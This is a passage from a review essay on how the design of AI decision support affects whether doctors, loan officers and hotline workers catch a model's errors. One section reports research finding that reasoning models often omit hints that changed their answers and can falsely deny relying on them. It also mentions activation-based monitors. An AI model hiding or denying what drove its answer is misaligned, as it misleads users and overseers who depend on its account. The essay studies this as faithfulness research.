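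Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of whether the advice was right. The step-by-step group still did better than the diagnosis-only group after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. They also compared the groups using only cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. As they point out, this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. With accuracy so high, most of the remaining cases must also have had correct advice, so the comparison provides little evidence about how doctors respond to errors.

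The figures for wrong diagnoses are more direct evidence of whether step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch errors, and they do not support that conclusion. Radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown the diagnosis alone. They were more discerning only than the group that saw lists. The reasoning seems to have made the largest difference when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, where it raised agreement from 81.2% to 94.0%. Doctors who were checking the argument should have become more doubtful when it was faulty. Each figure rests on a handful of cases, which were not always the same across formats, so the pattern needs confirmation.

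The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning, averaging 209 words to 189, so length cannot explain why they did worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. That can't be the whole reason, because the right diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases, and doctors often chose the top diagnosis when it was wrong. A ranking is also of limited help in a borderline case, because it does not show whether the first option is far ahead of the second or almost level with it.

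GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so no format produced complementary performance. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in each case, so it cannot show whether any format helps more near the decision boundary.

### Evidence and gradual disclosure

A system can show the material behind a recommendation instead of writing more about it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI fact-checking system. For each of eight claims, participants saw the system's verdict and its certainty, and could click to read the two documents it had used. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw one of why the system was more or less certain.

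| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The written explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. But people who had them read less of the evidence, which suggests they treated the explanation as a summary. This did no harm here, perhaps because most people still opened at least one document for each claim. A summary that leaves out the decisive passage could do more harm where the documents are long or hard to reach.

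People in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and they named the evidence as the most useful thing on the screen. Warren and colleagues attribute this success to the evidence, but every group saw it, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. People may also have done well because rejecting a verdict only meant asking for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, as a loan officer must.

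The participants also used the system's verdicts less often when its certainty was low (46.5% of the time, compared with 62.6%). This is sensible with a calibrated model, but it brought no benefit here because the researchers had chosen the claims so that verdicts with low certainty were right as often as the others.

Designers can also show the same explanation a little at a time, which is called gradual or progressive disclosure. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested this with 70 people who judged whether news items were true. For each item, they answered, saw a model's advice and answered again. The advice was wrong on 10 of the 25 items. In some trials, SHAP highlights appeared all at once, and in others people clicked to reveal them three words at a time, starting with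 the most influential.

| What people saw | Final answer matched right advice | Final answer matched wrong advice | Switched to the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 91.4% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| All highlights at once | 91.0% | 61.4% | 32.9% |
| Gradual highlights | 94.3% | 58.6% | 22.1% |
| Gradual highlights and a warning | 87.6% | 52.1% | 27.1% |

People switched to wrong advice less often when the highlights appeared gradually, but the difference could be due to chance. They also spent about twice as long looking at the advice (a median of 7.8 seconds, compared with 4.0), so any benefit might come from the delay rather than the order of the words.

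The warning, which Yao calls a boundary cue, stated that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. It was the same for every item, so it did not identify borderline cases. Adding it lowered agreement with right advice by 6.7 points and with wrong advice by 6.5. These differences are also uncertain, but they are consistent with a general warning making people more cautious without showing them where caution is needed. The warning about the unusual apartment, which appeared only on the cases that needed it, worked better.

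### Whether the written reasoning decided the answer

A radiologist who checks a language model's written reasoning may not be checking what led the model to its diagnosis. The written steps can influence the diagnosis, because the model processes its own earlier words as it continues, but so can parts of the input that the steps don't mention. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying how a model reached its decision.

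The completeness of an explanation matters less when a person can check the answer another way, as with a path through a maze. It matters a great deal in a close loan decision, because every reason the model gives could be true while the one that decided the outcome is missing.

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

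Some answers would have changed even without a hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose 30 answers switch to the hinted option after a hint, and a total of 4 switch to the two remaining options. Chance seems to produce about 2 switches per option, so it probably accounts for about 2 of the 30.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions. Their reasoning also tended to be longer when they left the hint out, so a detailed argument doesn't show that the model has disclosed what changed its answer. Newer models have replaced both, and their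 rates may differ.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, or, in Kulesza and colleagues' terms, sound but not complete. Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. On this view, showing more of the reasoning can help, though for someone with a borderline case an omission can be as serious as a falsehood.

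Asking the model directly does not reliably reveal what a partial explanation leaves out. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden asked models about unusual content in their instructions and found that they could deny relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers. Such a denial is worse than an omission, because a loan officer who asks whether income affected the recommendation could be falsely told that it did not.

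Hints are artificial, and a model may be more likely to mention an applicant's income than a leaked answer. The low rates at which models mention hints may therefore exaggerate how often they omit ordinary reasons. However, a small influence can change an answer only if the model was nearly undecided, so the test probably relies heavily on cases that resemble borderline ones. In clear cases, the same hint might not affect the answer, and omitting it from the reasoning would then do no harm.

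To test whether correcting one input changes a language model's answer, the officer would have to run the original and corrected versions of the case several times each, because a single changed answer could be due to chance. The officer would also have to suspect the right input first.

### Text translated from internal activity

Another approach examines a language model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. This activity consists of large sets of numbers that the model computes while working on a case. People cannot read these numbers directly, so researchers have begun to train language models to describe them in words. These descriptions could reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out.

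In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to obtain, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis of monitors for models in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

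The translation is also a model's output, so it can omit or invent things, and fluent wording is no more a reason to trust it than to trust a written diagnosis. Researchers can test the translation by inserting a hint and checking whether the translation mentions it. They can also alter the part of the internal activity that supposedly represents the hint and see whether the answer changes.

A tool can be good enough for monitoring but not for settling one person's case. Suppose an irrelevant influence decided 20 out of 100 borderline recommendations. A translation tool reveals it in 16 of them and never raises a false alarm. A reviewer who investigates those 16 will find most of the problems. Of the other 84 recommendations, 4 still depend on an influence the tool missed. When a doctor sees nothing suspicious in the description, the risk that the recommendation depends on such an influence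 is therefore about 5% instead of 20%. That is a substantial improvement, but the doctor still cannot tell from the description whether this patient is one of the four.

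## Designs that respond to uncertain or high-stakes cases

When an explanation doesn't show whether a recommendation is wrong, a doctor can ask for a second opinion and a bank can send the file to another officer. Doing this for every case would cost too much, so designers try to direct scrutiny to the cases that most need it. Many of their designs respond to the model's own uncertainty, which helps with borderline errors, but confident errors are harder to catch this way.

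### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender 100 units, while a review costs 2 units and catches 30% of wrong recommendations. If p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, a review saves 30 × p units on average, so it is worth its cost when p is above 2/30, or about 6.7%. If a calibrated model flags a case with a score of 0.52, the flag has a 48% chance of being wrong, and a review saves 14.4 units on average. At a score of 0.95, the chance of error is 5% and a review saves only 1.5 units, less than it costs. If errors cost ten times as much, the cut-off falls to about 0.67% and both cases are worth reviewing.

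This calculation ignores the harm that reviewers do when they overturn good advice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how people check automated work, points out that a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything if false alarms had no limit or cost. Let k be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, f the share of right ones, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of the review. A review then pays when

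p × k × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

If the reviewer overturns 30% of wrong recommendations (k) and 5% of right ones (f), the cut-off rises from 6.7% to 20%. Higher stakes no longer lower it much, because they also increase the loss from overturning good advice. With errors ten times as harmful, the cut-off is still about 15%, and it can never fall below f / (k + f), which is 14.3% here. Reviewing the flag at 0.95 would now do more harm than good, since it would save an average of 15 units by overturning wrong flags and lose 47.5 by overturning right ones.

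A false-alarm rate of 5% is lower than the rate for experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and 10% of the correct ratings. If their judgements follow the bell curves in the verification model, they could halve their false alarms by rejecting fewer ratings, but would then catch only about 30% of the errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, so noticing a problem did not always lead to a correction.

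Reviewing confident recommendations can still be worthwhile when one kind of mistake causes a greater loss than the other, or when the reviewer has evidence, such as a payslip, that makes false alarms rare. Suppose missing a disease causes a loss of 1,000 units and an unnecessary test causes a loss of 100. Reviewing an all-clear that has a 5% chance of being wrong then prevents an average loss of 15 units and adds a loss of 6.75, including false alarms. If both mistakes cause a loss of 1,000 units, reviewing the flag at 0.95 is worthwhile only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 1.4% of correct flags.

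The rule can also fail for borderline cases where the available information isn't enough to avoid errors. Reviewers then overturn right and wrong flags equally often. Slightly more than half of the flags at 0.52 are right, so the review costs 2 units and makes the decisions slightly worse.

### The reject option and deferral

Chow published a closely related rule in 1970 for software that can decline to answer, an ability known as the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. An error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of c, which must be below 0.5 for the software ever to reject. The software flags an applicant if the probability of default is above 1 − c, passes the applicant if it is below c, and otherwise gives no answer. With c at 0.2, it decides only when the probability is above 0.8 or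 below 0.2. The probability doesn't have to be exact, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The cost of handing a case to a person, c, has to include all the consequences, including the person's time and errors. If the person's time costs 2 units, an error costs 100, and the person working alone would be wrong on 20% of these cases, handing over a case costs 22 units on average. The software should then hand over any case where its own chance of error is above 22%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, explains that developers can train the component that decides when to hand over a case either after the model or together with it.

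The reject option addresses borderline errors but lets confident ones through. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed different thresholds for different classes. Separate thresholds can correct for a model that is generally too confident about one class, but not for a confident mistake about an unusual applicant.

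Learned deferral, in which software learns from past decisions when to withhold its recommendation and leave the case to a person, can do better in principle. It estimates how likely both the model and the person are to be right about each case. It could therefore hand over a case in which the model is confident but loan officers are better at judging that kind of applicant, and keep a borderline case on which they would only be guessing. The data is hard to get, because a lender needs past cases with both the officer's decision and the true outcome, but it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

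Researchers have mostly tested deferral in simulations, which assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without an AI system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions about three possible causes, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any predictions likely to mislead them.

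On the decisions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Deferral recovered part of this loss, but it also led clinicians to leave a condition untreated more often than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

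The trial probably overestimates the benefit of deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. About 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system would have to rely on something like the model's confidence, so it would hide more correct predictions and display some wrong ones made with high confidence.

A system that defers uncertain cases to people can still show them its prediction. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. But showing the prediction had almost no benefit over leaving the uncertain cases to people alone. Automating the confident cases saves time but leaves no one to catch the AI's confident errors.

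### Stated confidence

A simpler design shows the model's confidence and leaves every decision to the person. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered each question, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

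Showing the model's confidence helped people decide when to trust it. When confidence was above 80%, people who could see the figure chose the model's answer more often than people who could not. Those who could not see it trusted the model about equally at every level of confidence. The same pattern appeared when the researchers hid the model's answer and participants had to choose whether to delegate the decision.

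But seeing the model's confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low. Low confidence gave them a reason to doubt the model's prediction but did not help them make a better one. Some participants knew the person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use, but this did not significantly change the effect of showing confidence. That version was 83% accurate and the full one 84%, so knowing marital status gave participants little advantage.

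The researchers also gave nine people a bar chart of SHAP values instead of a confidence score. Nearly balanced bars could have alerted people to uncertain cases. The charts had no detectable effect on trust or accuracy, but nine people are too few to rule out an effect.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations on two tasks. In one, 100 university students solved visual puzzles by finding a missing panel. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each task. To correct a wrong answer, participants had to reject it and find the right one.

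| Task | What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Answer and written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

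On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many wrong answers as people who saw explanations. The differences among the four groups with AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the two groups faced different wrong answers.

The result reversed on the logic questions, where explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal problems better than visual ones. They also note that the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong logic answers. People cannot detect such errors from the model's displayed confidence, but they may find a flaw in its argument.

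Showing the probabilities, rather than the answer alone, made people 7.5 points more likely to correct a wrong logic answer but also 7.5 points less likely to accept a right one. If those differences are real, the display would help only when more than half of the answers were wrong. Probabilities take almost no time to read, but they can cause enough underreliance to cancel the benefit.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the model's puzzle answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the second, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. The whole gain would have come from keeping correct model answers that participants had rejected. The share of the model's wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, because the software would also have accepted some confident errors.

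### The model's record on similar cases

A model's confidence figure comes from the model itself, so it may be high even for the kinds of cases the model often gets wrong. Counting how often the model was right on similar cases with known outcomes provides an independent check that can reveal these confident errors. For example, a bank might find that a model is usually about 90% confident when it flags self-employed applicants, but that only 65% of those flags were correct.

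Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built such a record for a model that predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a decision tree to predict from a person's details whether the model would be right. Each end point of the tree grouped similar people. The display showed the model's accuracy for that group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. The 272 participants were split into five study groups. Each participant made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

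| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than the 80% they would have got by copying every prediction. Unlike the overall accuracy, both displays gave information about the case at hand.

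The model was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers had chosen four with both the confidence and the record below 80%, and four with both above it. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups followed the wrong prediction less often when the figure was low, as in borderline cases, and more often when it was high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by Wang, Gurney and others, applies the study to medicine and says the record is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results do not support this claim. People who saw the record followed overconfident wrong predictions slightly less often than those who saw the confidence figure, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups did worse on these cases than those who saw neither.

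The experiment also could not test the main advantage of a record. Behzad and colleagues selected cases where the record and the confidence agreed, so participants never saw a confident prediction beside a poor record. Their tree was also only 66% accurate at identifying whether the model was right, on data balanced between right and wrong predictions.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) provides more direct support. It tested statements about how a model performs on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on three kinds of task, these descriptions helped people to correct the model's failures and to rely on it where it was more accurate. Such a description can warn users of confident errors if the errors follow a pattern that the developer has already found. It takes little time to read, but it may lead users to reject correct recommendations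 for cases in the group.

### Cognitive forcing

A warning helps little if the person doesn't stop to think about it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made a suggestion with an explanation, and was wrong a quarter of the time because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, people had to click to see the suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

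| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, so forcing had no overall benefit.

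If people corrected more wrong suggestions with forcing but did equally well overall, they must have done worse when the AI was right, which suggests underreliance. The averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On these rough figures, forcing helps only when more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. That would rule out using it for every case a good model handles but would allow it for many borderline cases.

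Forcing did not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups spot the right ingredient, but only people with a high need for cognition also became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best substitute. In a hospital, forcing might therefore be most helpful to staff who already tend to think hard about their decisions.

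On average, users rated the forcing designs as more complex and trusted and liked them slightly, but not significantly, less. People with a high need for cognition benefited most from forcing, but they trusted and liked it significantly less than explanations shown at once. The others rated the two about equally. A hospital that chose software based on staff preference could end up with the version that led to more overreliance.

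Forcing does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can help people catch both borderline and confident errors, provided they know enough to find the right answer. The wrong suggestions in this experiment were fairly easy to catch because anyone could look at the plate. A 30-second wait on each of 40 loan files adds 20 minutes to the day. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, using the AI's uncertainty as one guide. This would avoid most of the added time but lose much of the protection against confident errors.

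### Support that adapts to the user's trust

Other designs respond to the person's state of mind. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked lay people to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

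Doctors' trust after one case predicted their behaviour on the next. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors with high trust accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When the AI was right, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The support then depended on the latest trust rating. If trust was below 5, people saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. At those moments, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Final decisions also became more accurate. Showing the explanations all the time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

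A 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A 10-second delay before the advice, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help people with low trust, which suggests that the content of the supporting explanations mattered. The added time is modest because most cases go ahead without a delay.

These gains depended on participants reporting their trust after every case, which few doctors would tolerate in a clinic. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from details of the interaction, such as the AI's recent accuracy, but their best estimate correlated only at about 0.5 with the reported trust. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, while a lender may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays. Each version of the diagnosis experiment had only 20 doctors.

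This design responds to the user's trust and ignores the case's margin, so it can reduce acceptance of both borderline and confident errors. But it can also give a counter-explanation for a recommendation that is clearly right, and nothing for a wrong one when the user's trust is moderate. High trust is sometimes justified, and if the AI is much more accurate than the user, making the user doubt it could increase underreliance.

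### Evidence for and against each option

All these designs centre on a recommendation or its absence. Miller proposed a different approach, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software presents evidence for and against each option, and the person weighs it without necessarily seeing a recommendation. One example is *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a tool that shows which features of a skin image support or count against each possible diagnosis.

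The tool gives each piece of evidence a weight. The weight is the logarithm of the evidence's probability if a diagnosis is true divided by its probability if the diagnosis is false. If a feature appears in 60% of cancers and 20% of harmless spots, it is three times as probable with cancer, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A feature that is more common in harmless spots has a negative weight and counts against cancer.

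*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments comparing this kind of display with recommendations and with explanations without a recommendation. People who saw the evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation.

The approach suits borderline cases because it shows a serious argument on each side, whereas a flag shows only which side scored slightly higher. It could also expose an error the model made with high confidence, if the strongest evidence is plainly absurd. But the evidence still comes from a model and can be partial. In the loan example, the mistyped income would count as weak evidence that the applicant will default, so a screen that shows only the strongest items would leave it out again.

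Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) therefore considers evaluative AI a better fit for experts who make important decisions and have time to explore the options. It acknowledges that even these experts may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a thesis that includes the earlier experiment on biographies, also studied how pilots choose another airport when they cannot land as planned. Zhang argues that software should support the steps leading to the decision, in small pieces that pilots can use as needed, and introduce any recommendation only towards the end. By then, pilots have their own view to compare it with, as in the forcing design in which people answer first. This part of the thesis relies mainly on qualitative studies,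 so it gives clearer evidence of what pilots find useful than of how many errors they would catch.

Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best way to make decisions at scale. A bank with thousands of applications could use recommendations for most of them and lay out the evidence on both sides only for those near the threshold. The extra time would then be manageable, but a loan officer would still see an ordinary recommendation whenever the model was confidently wrong.

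## Decision support in real workplaces and the rules that govern it

Researchers tested most of these designs on people who had a single task and little at stake. People who use decision support at work can open the full file or ask a supervisor, but they also have queues to clear and managers who may question an override. Studies of real workplaces show how these workers behave, but seldom establish whether the worker or the model was right. This missing evidence matters because lawmakers in the United States and the European Union rely on human review as a safeguard.

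### A software fault at a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call's risk from 1 to 20. Some of the scores were later wrong because a fault made database queries return zeros in place of the real values in a family's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers follow wrong scores.

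The tool predicts whether someone will report each child again and whether the authorities will place the child outside the home. It gives no explanation, and workers see only the highest score across both predictions and all the children involved. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

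Workers took the scoring tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers were also less likely to follow the mandatory label when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls shown with the label, but 57% of those shown with it only because of the fault. The evidence is clearer for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen displayed, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores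 that were too high, which they seemed to discount only in the top band.

None of this requires a worker to have noticed an error. Someone who listens to the caller, reads the records and treats the score as one more piece of evidence will investigate dangerous cases more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that the workers didn't discover it. They still protected some families from its effects, but people cannot report a fault they don't know about, so it continues to affect other cases.

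It probably helped that workers could still open the county's records, which held the correct values, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later might not do as well. The lack of an explanation may also have mattered, though its effect is harder to guess. A display of the inputs could have exposed the zeros, or it could have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The second is plausible because people in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents when they had a written explanation.

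The case resembles a borderline error in that most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and near 18 a small difference is enough to add or remove the label. But the 57% figure covers all the wrong labels, however far the correct score was from 18. A supervisor who had to approve an override also could not tell from the displayed number whether the label was borderline, because a call could display a 20 for the risk of another report while its placement score was only 18.

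In this study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from the one the tool would have produced without the fault. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, and the comparison does not measure how often workers caught those errors.

### What the hotline workers knew

Later fieldwork at the same agency helps explain how workers could do well without understanding the tool. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed workers who used it and found that they drew on details the model did not have, such as whether a caller in a custody dispute had a motive to exaggerate. Alur and colleagues' test detected the same kind of private information in emergency doctors. Such information can settle a borderline case because it does not depend on the evidence that put the case near the model's decision boundary.

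Workers also concentrated on whether the child was safe now, while the tool predicted future events. A worker who closes a call with a score of 19 may therefore accept the prediction and still think that this allegation does not justify a visit, so counting the decision as a rejected recommendation would be misleading. Workers also felt pressure from the organisation to agree with the score, which may have prevented other overrides.

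A companion study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The difference in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% under the workers and would have been 20% under the tool. The county never let the tool decide alone, so the comparison is hypothetical, and the smaller difference does not mean that the workers' individual decisions were more accurate.

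### Radiologists who could not see the reasons

A radiologist often looks at the same scan as the image-reading tool, whereas a hotline worker has a caller to listen to. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain.

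Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the tool's results into account in their final diagnoses. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to their own conclusions. This took a lot of time, and they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either routinely ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

Ignoring a tool and accepting its results both save the radiologist the work of finding out why their judgement differs from the tool's. Experimenters would record the first as underreliance and the second as overreliance. Both are hard to detect from hospital records, since a radiologist who always accepts the result will file the same report as one who checks it and agrees.

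Lebovitz and colleagues' account of the lung cancer group suggests that people can examine a result without an explanation, provided they have time and something to compare it with. It does not establish that the group made better diagnoses, because the researchers studied how radiologists worked. Examining an unexplained result is hardest when the scan is borderline. The radiologist is likely to be unsure already, and learning that a tool disagrees, without learning how strongly or why, does little to resolve the doubt.

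Clinicians do not always want more detail about the model. Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next. Some clinicians had learned how a system behaved by experimenting with it. The clinicians largely left it to their institutions to judge whether a system was trustworthy, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

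The clinicians' request is reasonable for a borderline case. A doctor who learns that a score is just over the threshold needs to know whether to repeat a test, call a colleague or wait, and a list of the three largest factors does not provide that information. However, eight clinicians are too few to represent the profession, and people do not always ask for what helps them, as with the users who preferred less effective designs.

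### Why records seldom show who was right

An organisation often cannot settle the matter by checking how rejected recommendations turned out, because the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome.

| Recommendation | If the person follows it | If the person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan | Nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid | The lender sees whether the applicant repays |
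| Investigate a family | A social worker visits and reports what they find | Usually nothing, unless someone calls again |
| Order a biopsy | A laboratory reports the result | Nothing, unless the disease appears later |

The hotline therefore learns most about the recommendations its workers follow, while the lender learns about the refusals its officers overturn. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this uneven feedback the selective labels problem in 2017.

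In the hotline study, outcomes are available only for investigated families, because a social worker decides after an investigation whether to offer services. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' decisions to investigate, but it does not show whether they were right to close other calls. Suppose the fault put the mandatory label on 100 calls, and workers investigated 57 and closed 43. If 12 of the 57 investigated families needed services, the total among all 100 could be anywhere from 12 to 55, depending on how many of the 43 other families also needed them.

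Even an observed outcome may mislead. The decision to offer services is another person's judgement and depends on the agency's resources. If the services work, a family that was at risk may later look as though it was never in danger. Alur and colleagues met the same difficulty with hospital treatment.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that uses differences in leniency between reviewers. Suppose a bank assigns applications at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 while a strict one approves 70. The bank knows how all 90 of the lenient officer's loans turned out. It can remove the 20 that the model considers riskiest and compare the default rate among the remaining 70 with the rate among the strict officer's 70. If the model's group has the lower default rate, the model was better than the strict officer at choosing whom else to refuse. The method compares the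 model with a person over many cases, so it cannot show whether a particular override was right.

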